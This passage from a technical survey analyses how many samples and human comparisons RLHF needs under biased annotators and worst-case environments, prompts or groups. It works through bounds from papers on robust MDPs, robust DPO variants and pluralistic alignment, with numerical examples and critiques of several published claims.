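A more pessimistic result comes from Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper about annotators who are biased in a share q of contexts. It compares two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in those contexts. The separation s is the average reward, over all contexts, that a learner loses by following the best policy for the wrong world. After n queries, according to Gaikwad's theorem, every learner has a worst-case shortfall of at least

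(s/4) · exp(−n · q · κ(b)), with κ(b) = 4b · atanh(2b).

The strength of the bias is b. In the proof, labels in the affected contexts favour a given action with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other, and κ(b) is the KL divergence between these two distributions. In all other contexts, labels favour the action with probability ½ in both worlds.

Here the error shrinks exponentially as the number of queries grows. With q = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the floor falls to 1% of the separation after about 794 queries, and by another factor of ten with every 568 more. The number of queries needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The floor in the paper's theorem falls to zero, despite the subtitle "Why the Gap Always Wins".

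Gaikwad also proposes a calibration oracle, which identifies the affected contexts. With it, a majority vote reaches a shortfall of 1% of the separation after about 4,600 contexts. Only about 230 of these are affected, and the learner can skip the rest without asking for a label. The n in the lower bound must also count contexts rather than labels, because a learner that skipped the unaffected contexts would get more information from n labels than the proof allows.

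A more serious problem with the construction is that, in the paper's synthetic example, labels in the affected contexts have the same distribution in both worlds. Under the stated rule, these labels favour the truly better action with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other, but the better action also changes between worlds. Suppose b = 0.1 and action a₁ is better in the first world, so labels favour it 60% of the time. In the second world a₀ is better and labels favour it 40% of the time, so they still favour a₁ 60% of the time.

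Applied literally, the rule makes the data identical in both worlds. The learner's shortfalls in the two worlds add up to s, so at least one is s/2 or more, whatever the number of queries. The calibration oracle doesn't help, because it lets the learner collect any number of labels from the affected contexts, but those labels show the same 60% majority for a₁ in both worlds.

The published formula is correct if labels instead favour the truly better action with probability ½ + b in both worlds. The annotators' answers are then noisy rather than biased against the truth, and the task is the familiar two-answer problem in which a share q of comparisons is informative.

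| Queries | Floor if labels are noisy but honest | Floor if labels are reversed in one world |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 s | 0.5 s |
| 794 | 0.01 s | 0.5 s |
| 2,000 | 0.00008 s | 0.5 s |

Under the honest rule, more labels solve the problem even without the oracle, and the oracle only saves the effort of labelling uninformative contexts. Under the literal rule, the result is an impossibility theorem stronger than the one Gaikwad states, and the claim that the oracle is sufficient is false. The working paper describes simulations but has placeholders instead of their figures, so no experiment helps to decide between the two readings.

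To overcome a real reversal, the learner needs evidence about the direction of the bias. If annotators are reversed in all the affected contexts, one label from a fully reliable source in any of those contexts is enough. A control question with a known answer would also work if annotators make the same kind of mistake on it. If their answers split 60 to 40, about 65 independent responses would show with 95% confidence whether the majority is right. The calibration oracle would then be useful after all, because it would show where to ask the control question.

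## What training for a worst-case environment costs

A policy learned from perfect labels can still fail if the environment changes after training. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning guards against this by evaluating each policy in the worst environment in an uncertainty set. It requires either fewer samples than ordinary reinforcement learning or far more, depending on the distance measure used to define the set.

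The theorems behind this answer assume that the learner knows the reward function. They measure sample size in observed transitions rather than human comparisons, so working out what they imply for RLHF takes further argument.

### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ, but a whole set of transition models instead of one. The set is centred on P⁰, the transition probabilities of the training environment. For each state s and action a, it contains every distribution over next states within distance ρ of P⁰(· | s, a). The robust value of a policy π is

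V_ρ^π(s) = min over P in the set of V_P^π(s),

where V_P^π is the policy's ordinary value in environment P. A policy is now ε-optimal if its robust value is within ε of the best achievable robust value.

The uncertainty set is usually rectangular. This means that an imaginary adversary picks the distribution for each state and action separately, so a planner can work out the adversary's choices one step at a time. The optimal robust values satisfy the robust Bellman equation

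Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P(· | s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The ordinary Bellman equation is the same except that it uses P⁰ instead of the minimum. Each application of either equation shrinks the error by a factor of γ.

Rectangularity lets the adversary do more damage than most real changes would. A floor that is more slippery than expected is usually slippery everywhere, which may even help with some movements. A rectangular adversary can make every movement go wrong at once, each in a different way.

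One common distance is total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 4 with probability 0.3. The next state is then worth 8.2 on average. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the best outcome to the worst state anywhere in the environment. If that state is worth 0, the average falls to 7.2. The adversary can do this even if the action never leads to that state in training.

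The learner uses a simulator of the training environment to draw N next states for each state-action pair, or NSA in total. It then estimates P⁰ from these samples and places the uncertainty set around the estimate.

### Why robustness can be cheaper

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for total variation the necessary and sufficient number of samples is of order

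SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, ρ} · ε²),

up to logarithms and for small enough ε. The standard count is SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). The two agree when ρ is below 1 − γ, and for larger radii the robust problem becomes easier in proportion to ρ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, and leaving out SA/ε² and constants, the standard problem needs 10⁶ samples and the robust one 10⁵. Earlier work couldn't settle which problem was harder, because its upper bounds for the robust problem all lay above the standard count and its lower bounds below it.

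The saving arises because the adversary makes states more alike. From any state, it can send the process to the worst state with probability ρ. Let M be the highest robust value of any state and m the lowest. Rewards are at most 1, so

M ≤ 1 + γ · ((1 − ρ)M + ρm).

Since values are never negative, the spread M − m is at most 1/(1 − γ + γρ). For γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 without an adversary and about 9 with ρ = 0.1, so a learner that slightly misjudges where an action leads makes a smaller mistake when there is an adversary. In the proof, the number of samples per state-action pair is roughly the spread multiplied by 1/((1 − γ)²ε²). Replacing a spread of 1/(1 − γ) with one of 1/ρ gives the formula above. The other two factors of 1/(1 − γ) remain because the process continues after the adversary sends the learner to the worst state, so errors keep accumulating.

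This reduction in samples depends on measuring ε in absolute terms. If the error must instead be at most a fixed fraction c of the largest possible spread, the standard problem needs about 100/c² samples per pair and the robust one about 1,000/c². Absolute error is the usual criterion, but a developer who cares about distinguishing good states from bad ones may need more samples for the robust problem.

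At ρ = 1, the adversary chooses every next state, and the best robust policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A learner that knows the rewards therefore needs no samples. The resulting policy may perform very poorly in the training environment because it ignores where its actions usually lead.

### Why it can cost far more

Shi and colleagues also study the χ² divergence, which is the average of (1 − P/P⁰)² under P⁰. For radii below about 1 − γ, their lower bound equals the standard count. For larger radii it is of order

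ρSA / (min{1, (1 − γ)⁴(1 + ρ)⁴} · ε²),

while their algorithm needs about SA(1 + ρ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). When ρ is about 1, the two agree up to constants and logarithms, and robustness then multiplies the number of samples by 1/(1 − γ).

Rare events account for the extra samples. Suppose a bad event has a small probability p in training. From N samples, a learner can estimate p to within about √(p/N). Under total variation, the adversary adds ρ to this probability, which leaves the error unchanged. Under χ², it can raise the probability to about √(ρp), which the learner can estimate only to within about ½√(ρ/N), however small p is. In the standard problem, a bad event of probability 1 − γ is already likely within the effective horizon, and the learner can estimate its probability to within √((1 − γ)/N). The squared ratio of the χ² error to the standard error is about ρ/(1 − γ), apart from a factor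 of 4. For moderate ρ, the lower bound is also about ρ/(1 − γ) times the standard sample count.

Much less is known about large χ² radii. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 100, the lower bound is about 100 and the upper bound is about 10¹⁰, again leaving out SA/ε². The lower bound rises with ρ and passes the 10⁶ for standard RL at ρ = 10⁶. A radius that large lets the adversary make a one-in-a-million event certain, which is more protection than most developers would want.

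KL divergence is another common choice. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove a lower bound of order

ρe^ρ · SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

for radii from 1 − γ up to log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the training environment. For a constant radius, this is of order e^ρ · SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

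A small example shows how sensitive the worst case can be. A broken machine earns nothing. At each step someone tries to repair it, and once the repair succeeds, the machine earns 1 per step forever. The adversary has a KL radius of 1, and γ is 0.99. It can make repairs fail more often, but it can't break the machine again, because the KL divergence is infinite if it gives any probability to a next state that is impossible in training.

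| Repair fails in training | Value in training | Repair succeeds in the worst case | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 98.5 | 0.77% | 43 |
| 36% | 98.4 | 0.29% | 22 |
| 37% | 98.4 | 0% | 0 |

The difference between repairs failing 35% and 36% of the time hardly matters in the training environment, but it halves the value in the worst case. By the two-point method, telling these two rates apart with 5% error takes at least about 7,400 samples.

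The last row covers radii beyond the threshold. An adversary with radius ρ can make any event certain if its probability is at least e^(−ρ), which is 36.8% for ρ = 1. When ρ reaches log(1/p_min), this applies to every possible next state, and the adversary always picks the worst one. The learner then only needs to learn which next states are possible, not how likely they are. The required number of samples drops to about SA/p_min, which doesn't depend on ε. For p_min = 0.01, the threshold is 4.6, and the requirement drops from a lower bound of about 4.6 × 10¹⁰/ε² samples per state-action pair just below it to about 100 beyond it.

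Very rare transitions can further increase the number of samples needed. A second lower bound by Wang, Bastian and colleagues is of order ρ²SA/((1 − γ)²p_minε²). With ρ = 1, γ = 0.99 and p_min = 10⁻⁶, it multiplies SA/ε² by 10¹⁰, compared with about 3 × 10⁸ for the first bound. Their upper bound falls to the standard sample count when ρ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, so a little KL robustness requires almost no extra samples.

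The following table compares the distances at γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1. The KL row assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. The sample counts leave out SA/ε², constants and logarithms.

| Distance | A 50% event can rise to | A 1% event can rise to | An impossible event can rise to | Samples necessary | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 50% | 1% | 0% | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
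| Total variation | 60% | 11% | 10% | 10⁵ | 10⁵ |
| χ² | 66% | 4% | 0% | 7 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| KL | 72% | 8% | 0% | 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |

The same radius allows different changes under each distance, so the rows don't represent equal protection. Still, total variation gives the adversary the most power over rare and impossible events, and learning under it takes the least data. The amount of data needed depends more on how precisely the learner must know P⁰ to predict the harm an adversary can do than on how large that harm is.

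### Robustness in only some places

The total-variation result assumes the adversary has the full radius ρ at every state and action. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) allow any radius up to ρ at each state-action pair. They judge policies by their long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

The effective horizon then gives way to the bias span, which measures how much total reward the starting state can gain or lose relative to the long-run average. Let B₀ be the span for the best policy in the training environment and B_ρ the span for the robust problem. Without uncertainty, the number of samples needed is of order SA · B₀/ε². With it, the necessary and sufficient number is of order

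(SA/ε²) · min{B₀, B_ρ} if ε is larger than about ρB₀, and

(SA/ε²) · (min{B₀, B_ρ} + ρB_ρ²) if ε is smaller.

A suitable policy that is optimal in the training environment loses at most ρB₀ in the worst case, so the learner can ignore the adversary if ε is larger than ρB₀. If ε is smaller, robustness adds the term ρB_ρ².

This term arises, for example, when a lucky transition is worth B and happens with probability slightly above ρ. The adversary can cancel all but the small excess over ρ, so the robust value depends only on that excess. But the learner has to estimate the excess from samples in which the transition happens with its full probability. The value of each sample has a variance of about ρB², so an error of at most ε takes about ρB²/ε² samples.

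With B₀ = B_ρ = 100 and ρ = 0.1, robustness raises the factor multiplying SA/ε² from 100 to 1,100. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the discounted result, in which a fixed radius can reduce the number of samples. The spread of values explains the difference. If the adversary has the full radius everywhere, the argument about M and m limits B_ρ to 1/ρ, which is 10 here, so ρB_ρ² can't exceed B_ρ and the factor is at most 20, below the original 100. If the adversary has no power over some transitions, the spread can stay large while errors elsewhere still matter. A developer who exempts well-understood parts of the environment may therefore need more samples than one who treats everything as uncertain.

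### When the data are fixed

So far the learner could sample every state and action. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, consider a fixed dataset from the training environment and a KL uncertainty set. Coverage now has to account for the adversary as well as for the policy. Their robust coverage coefficient is

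C_rob = max of min{d_P(s, a), 1/S} / d_data(s, a),

where d_P(s, a) is how often the best robust policy visits a state-action pair in environment P, and d_data(s, a) is how often the data do. The maximum covers all pairs and steps and every environment in the uncertainty set.

Suppose that at one point on its route, a robot slips into a ditch in 1% of the recorded steps, and that the data come from the best robust policy. Ordinary coverage of the ditch is then perfect, with a ratio of 1. An adversary with a KL radius of 0.1 can raise the chance of slipping to about 8%, so the robust ratio is about 8. Relative to the ditch's importance, the data contain only about an eighth as much experience of it as they seem to.

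For radii below about 1 − γ, every algorithm needs at least on the order of S · C_rob/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples on some problem. For radii comparable to log(1/P_min), the lower bound is

S · C_rob / (P_min · ρ² · (1 − γ)² · ε²),

where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters in training. Shi and Chi's algorithm, which subtracts a penalty for uncertain estimates, needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as many, or 10,000 times as many for γ = 0.99. As with ordinary offline learning, the data don't have to cover every action, but they do have to cover wherever the best robust policy might end up in any environment in the set.

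### What follows for comparisons

A limited literature search found no lower bound that covers both an uncertain environment and human comparisons, but combining the two kinds of result gives a weak one. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, hiding the rewards can't reduce the number of transitions needed, so all the lower bounds above apply to RLHF as bounds on the number of interactions with the environment.

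The number of comparisons also has a lower bound, which doesn't depend on ρ. The earlier argument for a minimum of order H²SA/ε² comparisons used problems in which the next state never depends on the action. If the best action is also worth the same in every state, the adversary can't reduce the value of the best policy. A policy that often picks the wrong action still loses at least as much in the worst environment as in training. The argument therefore still applies, with the effective horizon in place of H, and suggests a minimum of order SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) comparisons.

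With γ = 0.99 and the factor SA/ε² left out, the learner needs 10⁴ human comparisons at any radius ρ. Under total variation, the number of simulator transitions it needs falls from 10⁶ without uncertainty to 10⁵ at ρ = 0.1 and 20,000 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1, it needs no transitions but still needs all the comparisons to find the action with the highest immediate reward.

Upper bounds combine just as simply in the easiest case, where the learner has a simulator and a separate reward for each state-action pair, and people can compare any two pairs directly. Tabular algorithms' tolerance of reward errors then carries over to robust learning, because the bound on the resulting error in a policy's value holds in every environment, including the worst one. About SA/(α²(1 − γ)²ε²) comparisons are enough, where α is the link slope, and this number is added to the number of transitions rather than multiplied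 by it.

The argument breaks down when people compare only trajectories from the training environment. For example, a robot might always stay on a path in training and earn a reward of 1 per step. Off the path, one of two actions earns ½ and the other earns nothing, and both bring the robot back. No training trajectory leaves the path, so people can't learn which action is better from any number of comparisons. Under total variation with ρ = 0.1, the adversary pushes the robot off the path about once in ten steps. For γ = 0.99, the wrong action then lowers robust value by about 5, and every learner loses at least about 2.5 on one of the two possible problems. A KL or χ² adversary couldn't push the robot off the path at all. With these distances, the difficulty comes from states that are rare in training, and each comparison that bears on those states counts for more. How many comparisons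 this takes in general is unknown.

Errors in the model of the environment can also distort the reward estimate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that can't observe the state directly and infers it using an imperfect model of the transitions. The learner therefore fits a reward to people's answers using slightly wrong features of the trajectories they compared. In such a setting, one can't simply add a bound for learning the environment to a bound for learning the reward.

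The closest theoretical result is the one by Ni and Lai on the average reward over the worst share a of outcomes. This objective is itself a worst case: the adversary can make any trajectory up to 1/a times as likely, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. Unlike a rectangular adversary, it has one budget for the whole trajectory instead of a new one at each step. When the transitions are unknown, Ni and Lai's regret bound over K episodes gains a term of order

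(H/a) · (SA + S√(AK)),

which doesn't depend on the labels. For 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and a = 10%, this term exceeds K until K is about a million. It is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that robustness makes RLHF this expensive. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* does give a lower bound for comparisons with unknown transitions, but it judges the policy only in the environment where it was trained. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the uncertainty set surrounds the distribution of the training data, not the transitions.

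Experiments suggest that the kind of feedback matters too. *MAVRL* (2026), which infers rewards from several types of feedback at once, tested policies after changing the environment's dynamics. The changes included more random movement in grid worlds and different gravity and wind in a lunar-landing task. Policies based on combined feedback generally lost less performance than those based on a single type or on imitation. The experiments didn't measure how many comparisons a learner needs to reach a given worst-case performance.

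## What training for worst-case prompts, annotators and groups costs

An adversary can change the prompts or people's preferences instead of the environment. Distributionally robust preference learning guards against this by minimising the policy's worst loss over all data distributions near the one that produced the comparisons. This takes fewer extra comparisons than the first guarantees suggested, unless the worst case involves prompts or people that rarely appear in the data.

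### Direct preference optimization against an adversary

Most of these methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO). By the formula for the best penalised policy, each policy π corresponds to a reward of β · log(π/π_base), up to a constant that comparisons can't detect. Under Bradley–Terry, π therefore implies that answer y₁ beats y₂ with probability σ(m), where the margin m is

m = β · [ log(π(y₁ | x)/π_base(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_base(y₂ | x)) ].

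DPO takes y₁ to be the answer the annotator preferred and minimises the average of −log σ(m). The robust version minimises

max over P with D(P, P⁰) ≤ ρ of E_P[−log σ(m)],

where P⁰ is the distribution of the training data and D is a measure of distance.

Robust training can reduce reward even with unlimited data. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. An adversary with a KL radius of 0.005 can make the vote even. The margin with the smallest worst-case loss is then zero, so the robust policy keeps the base policy's odds between A and B and ignores the preference. The guarantees below cover how quickly a learner approaches the robust optimum, but not how much reward that optimum gives up.

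### A total-variation ball

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* mainly addresses changes in the prompts, which it measures by total variation distance. In each training step, the algorithm draws a minibatch of comparisons and moves a share ρ of the weight from those with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. The paper applies this reweighting to reward models, to DPO and to PPO, a standard algorithm for training a policy against a reward model.

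For linear rewards, the paper proves that about 1/ε² steps, each with about 1/ε² comparisons, are enough to bring the reward model's worst-case loss within ε of the minimum. The total is about 1/ε⁴ comparisons if every minibatch is new. The published algorithm draws its minibatches from a stored dataset and can reuse labels, in which case the total measures computation more than human effort. The totals for DPO and for the policy step are also of order 1/ε⁴. All three are upper bounds, and the paper proves no lower bound.

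As stated, the theorem for reward models can't hold for every data distribution. Suppose one comparison in a million has a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary raises the share of such comparisons to about 0.1, so the worst-case loss is about 0.1. A minibatch of 1,000 nearly always contains none of them, so its worst-case loss is 0. The proof relies on the gap between these two losses shrinking as minibatches grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how rare such comparisons are. The theorem for the policy step avoids this problem by assuming that every prompt has a probability of at least some positive ν, and its minibatch size grows like 1/ν².

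When some prompts are rare, robust learning needs many comparisons, whatever the algorithm. Suppose users write a certain prompt once in a thousand times, and its two answers differ in reward by 0.2 but are both worth less than the answers to any other prompt. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary raises the prompt's share to about a tenth, so choosing the wrong answer lowers the worst-case reward by about 0.02. By the two-point method, finding the better answer takes at least about 81 comparisons on this prompt. That requires about 81,000 comparisons in total if prompts arrive at random, but only 81 if the learner can choose them. In ordinary learning, the same mistake lowers the average reward by only 0.0002, so a learner that aims for an accuracy of 0.01 can ignore it. Total variation needed the fewest samples of any distance for uncertain transitions because the learner knew the rewards everywhere,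 but here it has to learn them.

The experiments used 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset to train reward models based on Gemma-2B. The figures below are percentages of correct rankings on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Radius ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
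| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best radius raised the average by 0.6 points, about one standard error, with reasoning scores rising and hard chat scores falling. At ρ = 1, each step learns only from the comparison the model currently gets most wrong. Some of these runs probably failed completely, since the standard error of their average is 8.7 points and a separately reported run still did well on most of the reasoning subsets.

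Robust DPO did better. Its accuracy on MT-Bench, which tests a different distribution, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training distribution also rose, from 60.9% to 62.2%. Trading average performance for worst-case protection wouldn't explain this second increase, so part of the gain may come from training more on difficult comparisons.

### Shifts in the joint distribution

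*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary change the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels within an uncertainty set. WDPO defines this set by the Wasserstein distance, which increases with how far the adversary moves probability between data points, and KLDPO defines it by the KL divergence. The analysis assumes that the policy is log-linear in d features and that, under every distribution in the set, the data vary by at least λ in every feature direction.

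With WDPO and KLDPO, the learned parameters provably approach the robust optimum at the rate n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. The bounds also have large constants. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and parameter vectors of length at most 1, the WDPO bound at 95% confidence is too loose to exclude any parameter vector until n reaches about 27 million. The KLDPO bound has a further factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

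The slow rate comes from the proof, which bounds the random error in the average loss separately at the learned parameters and at the optimum. Near the optimum, the excess loss grows like the square of the distance, so a loss error of order 1/√n allows a distance of order n^(−1/4). But the same comparisons determine the loss at both points, so most of the error cancels when the points are close. Xu and colleagues left a better rate as an open question.

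Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, exploit this cancellation. They derive a squared parameter error of order d/n, up to logarithms, for their own method and for WDPO and KLDPO, so reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε² comparisons. They call this rate minimax-optimal, and it equals the rate for non-robust learning. At radius zero the robust problem is the ordinary one, so no guarantee that covers all radii can improve on this rate. The comparison with ordinary learning doesn't establish whether the rate is also the best possible at a fixed positive radius.

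DRO-REBEL fits the policy to differences in a reward model's scores. This removes the logistic slope from the constants, and with it the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. It doesn't reduce the number of human comparisons needed, because the reward model still has to be trained on them.

Xu and colleagues tested their methods on labels from reward models. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that gave increasing weight to anger. DPO performed best when the evaluation preferences matched the training preferences but got worse as they shifted, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained Llama models and tested them on general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised the score for instruction following from 0.62 to 0.75 and for mathematics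 from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered it for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36.

These benchmarks don't directly measure a shift in preferences, and the tested algorithms are approximations. The tested version of WDPO penalizes the gradient of the loss, which is equivalent to the Wasserstein objective only if the radius shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the size of the dataset. Protection against a change in users' preferences then fades as the dataset grows.

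### Shifts in the labels alone

An adversary that can reweight the joint distribution may concentrate on prompts that hardly anyone writes. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore let only the label probabilities vary. They argue that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people prefer. If q is the recorded probability that y₁ beats y₂, their method, DPO-PRO, allows any p with

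(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The worst p lies √(ρq(1 − q)) from q, in the direction that contradicts the policy. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, the robust loss is the DPO loss plus √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|. The added term penalises large margins where annotators disagree and is zero where they are unanimous. With ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero for every pair whose vote lies between about 35% and 65%. For a reward gap of 2, the best margin shrinks from 2 to 1.26.

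DPO-PRO needs q, the share of people who prefer one response in a pair. A single label gives only 0 or 1, which makes the penalty vanish and reduces DPO-PRO to DPO. Estimating a share near 50% to within five points with 95% confidence takes about 385 answers per pair. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several votes or using the probabilities from a language model or reward model. They prove that the penalty form is exact and that the gradient is unbiased, but these results don't show how many comparisons are needed. If q is known, the robust loss is an ordinary average over the compared pairs, so there is no obvious reason for a slower rate than DPO's.

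They report that DPO-PRO handles noisy labels better than other DPO variants. In their benchmark test, each training label was reversed with some probability. But random reversals already make gaps look too small, and DPO-PRO shrinks them further. In the earlier example, where reversing one label in ten makes a gap of 2 look like 1.4, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 reduces the estimate to 0.75, when the correct adjustment would increase it. Any improvement on such data presumably comes from less overfitting, not from a better estimate of the gaps.

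### Three levels at once

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) let an adversary shift the proportions of groups, the prompts within each group, and the label probabilities for each pair, with a separate radius for each level. In training, these shifts become a heavier weight on the groups with the highest loss, small harmful changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, and a penalty on the margin.

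Their bound on the parameter error shrinks like the fourth root of the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε⁴ comparisons from that group. If the group supplies 1% of randomly collected data, the total is a hundred times as large. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of groups. This is again an upper bound without a matching lower bound. Its proof gets from the loss to the parameters in the same way as the first proof for WDPO, so the exponent can probably be improved. With randomly collected data, some dependence on the smallest group is unavoidable, for the same reason as with rare prompts. A developer can avoid this problem by recruiting from each group separately.

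Weighting groups by their loss can also leave a policy with little training on clear preferences. Suppose one group prefers A to B 55% of the time on its prompts, while another prefers C to D 88% of the time on different prompts. The first group's loss can't fall below 0.688, even for a perfect policy, and a policy that ignores all preferences has a loss of 0.693. If only the highest loss counts, a margin of about 0.013 is enough for the second group, although its true margin is 2, because the first group's loss is then the higher one. TPO's radius on the group proportions limits this effect, and comparing each group's loss with the lowest it could achieve would remove it.

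### Groups that want opposite things

All of these methods still produce one policy from one set of parameters. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when groups disagree. Minimising the usual loss fits the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by how many comparisons each group contributes. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B with a reward gap of 2, and the other 30% prefer B to A with the same gap. A then wins 65% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward puts it ahead by 0.63. The fitted reward describes neither group, and a policy that maximises it always gives A.

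More comparisons don't help. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, even with infinite data, the distance between the fitted reward parameters and those of group u is at least

v(1 − w) / (4D),

where w is the group's share, D limits the length of the feature vectors, and v measures how much further the group's preferences lie from those of some reference group than any other group's do. A second theorem turns this into a lower bound on the penalised reward that the group loses. (As printed, that bound is proportional to v(1 − w). Under a KL penalty, small differences in reward cost only their square, so the factor should presumably be squared.) Neither bound contains a number of samples, because the error comes from the model.

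Their alternative learns a separate reward for each group and maximises the reward of the group that does worst. In the example, if everyone's preferred answer is worth 2 and the other is worth 0, always giving A earns 2 for the majority and nothing for the minority. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time, and both groups earn 1. The average over all people falls from 1.4 to 1, so choosing between the policies requires a judgement about fairness, which more data can't replace. If the system knew which group a user belonged to, it could earn 2 for everyone.

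The max-min policy also requires a different kind of data. If each annotator answers only once and anonymously, the 70/30 population produces exactly the same labels as one in which everyone prefers A by 0.63, where the right policy is always to choose A. Any single policy therefore loses at least about 0.24 by the max-min standard in one of the two populations, however many comparisons are collected. The populations can be distinguished if each annotator judges the pair twice independently. The two answers then agree 79% of the time in the divided population and 55% of the time in the uniform one, and the two-point lower bound falls to about 11 annotators.

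In an experiment with film reviews, most of the simulated annotators preferred positive sentiment and a minority preferred short texts. A GPT-2 model trained with a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not account for length. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method satisfied both preferences better, including with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Learning many rewards need not multiply the work by the number of groups if the rewards have something in common. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) considers M parties whose rewards depend on the same r combinations of d features. With n comparisons from each party, the shortfall is at most of order

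C* · √( (r² + d·r²·log d/M + log(M/δ)) / n ),

where C* measures coverage for the parties together and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For d = 768, r = 5 and M = 1,000, the terms in the numerator add up to about 160, whereas learning each reward separately would involve all 768 dimensions. The paper also gives a lower bound, and attributes the added difficulty to needing separate samples from each party and to possibly worse coverage.

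### The "Alignment Trilemma"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic. They argue in *Position* that RLHF can't be representative of diverse values, robust and tractable all at once. They claim that achieving representativeness to within 0.01 and robustness to within 0.001 for a global population requires Ω(2^d) operations, where d is the dimension of the context. For a context with 50 yes/no attributes, 2^d is about 10¹⁵.

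The paper doesn't give a full proof, and its limitations section calls the arguments "complexity sketches" that may overstate the resources needed. Two of its lower bounds also conflict. One is proportional to the number of people in the population. The other has n in the denominator, and the paper elsewhere uses n for population size, so on that reading alignment would take fewer resources with a larger population.

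The definitions themselves don't lead to an exponential. A policy is ε-representative if its estimated value is within ε of its average value to the population. For one fixed policy and values between 0 and 1, this is the estimation of a mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 randomly drawn people give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, and the size of the population doesn't matter. For 2⁵⁰ candidate policies at once, the number rises only to about 192,000 people, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. (Nobody could rate that many policies, so this counts people and not judgements.)

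A policy is δ-robust if its average value stays above a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ when a perturbation is drawn at random. This definition allows the policy to fail on up to a share δ of perturbations, although the text describes them as worst-case. To check a fixed policy for δ = 0.001, one can draw 2,995 perturbations and see whether any fails. If 58,500 people rate the policy under each, all the averages are accurate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The total is 175 million ratings regardless of how many contexts exist, which is close to the 10⁷ to 10⁸ samples that Sahoo and colleagues give for true global representation.

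Finding a good policy can be much harder than checking one, and the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Suppose d attributes define 2^d contexts, and knowing the better of two answers in one context doesn't help predict the better answer in any other. To do better than guessing in 99.9% of contexts, the learner needs comparisons from nearly all of them. With a gap of 0.2 and about 81 comparisons per context, that is 85 million comparisons for d = 20 and about 9 × 10¹⁶ for d = 50. Sahoo and colleagues would be right about this case. But the exponential growth comes from the lack of any pattern in the preferences, not from the diversity of the population, since a single person with preferences like these would be just as hard to learn from.

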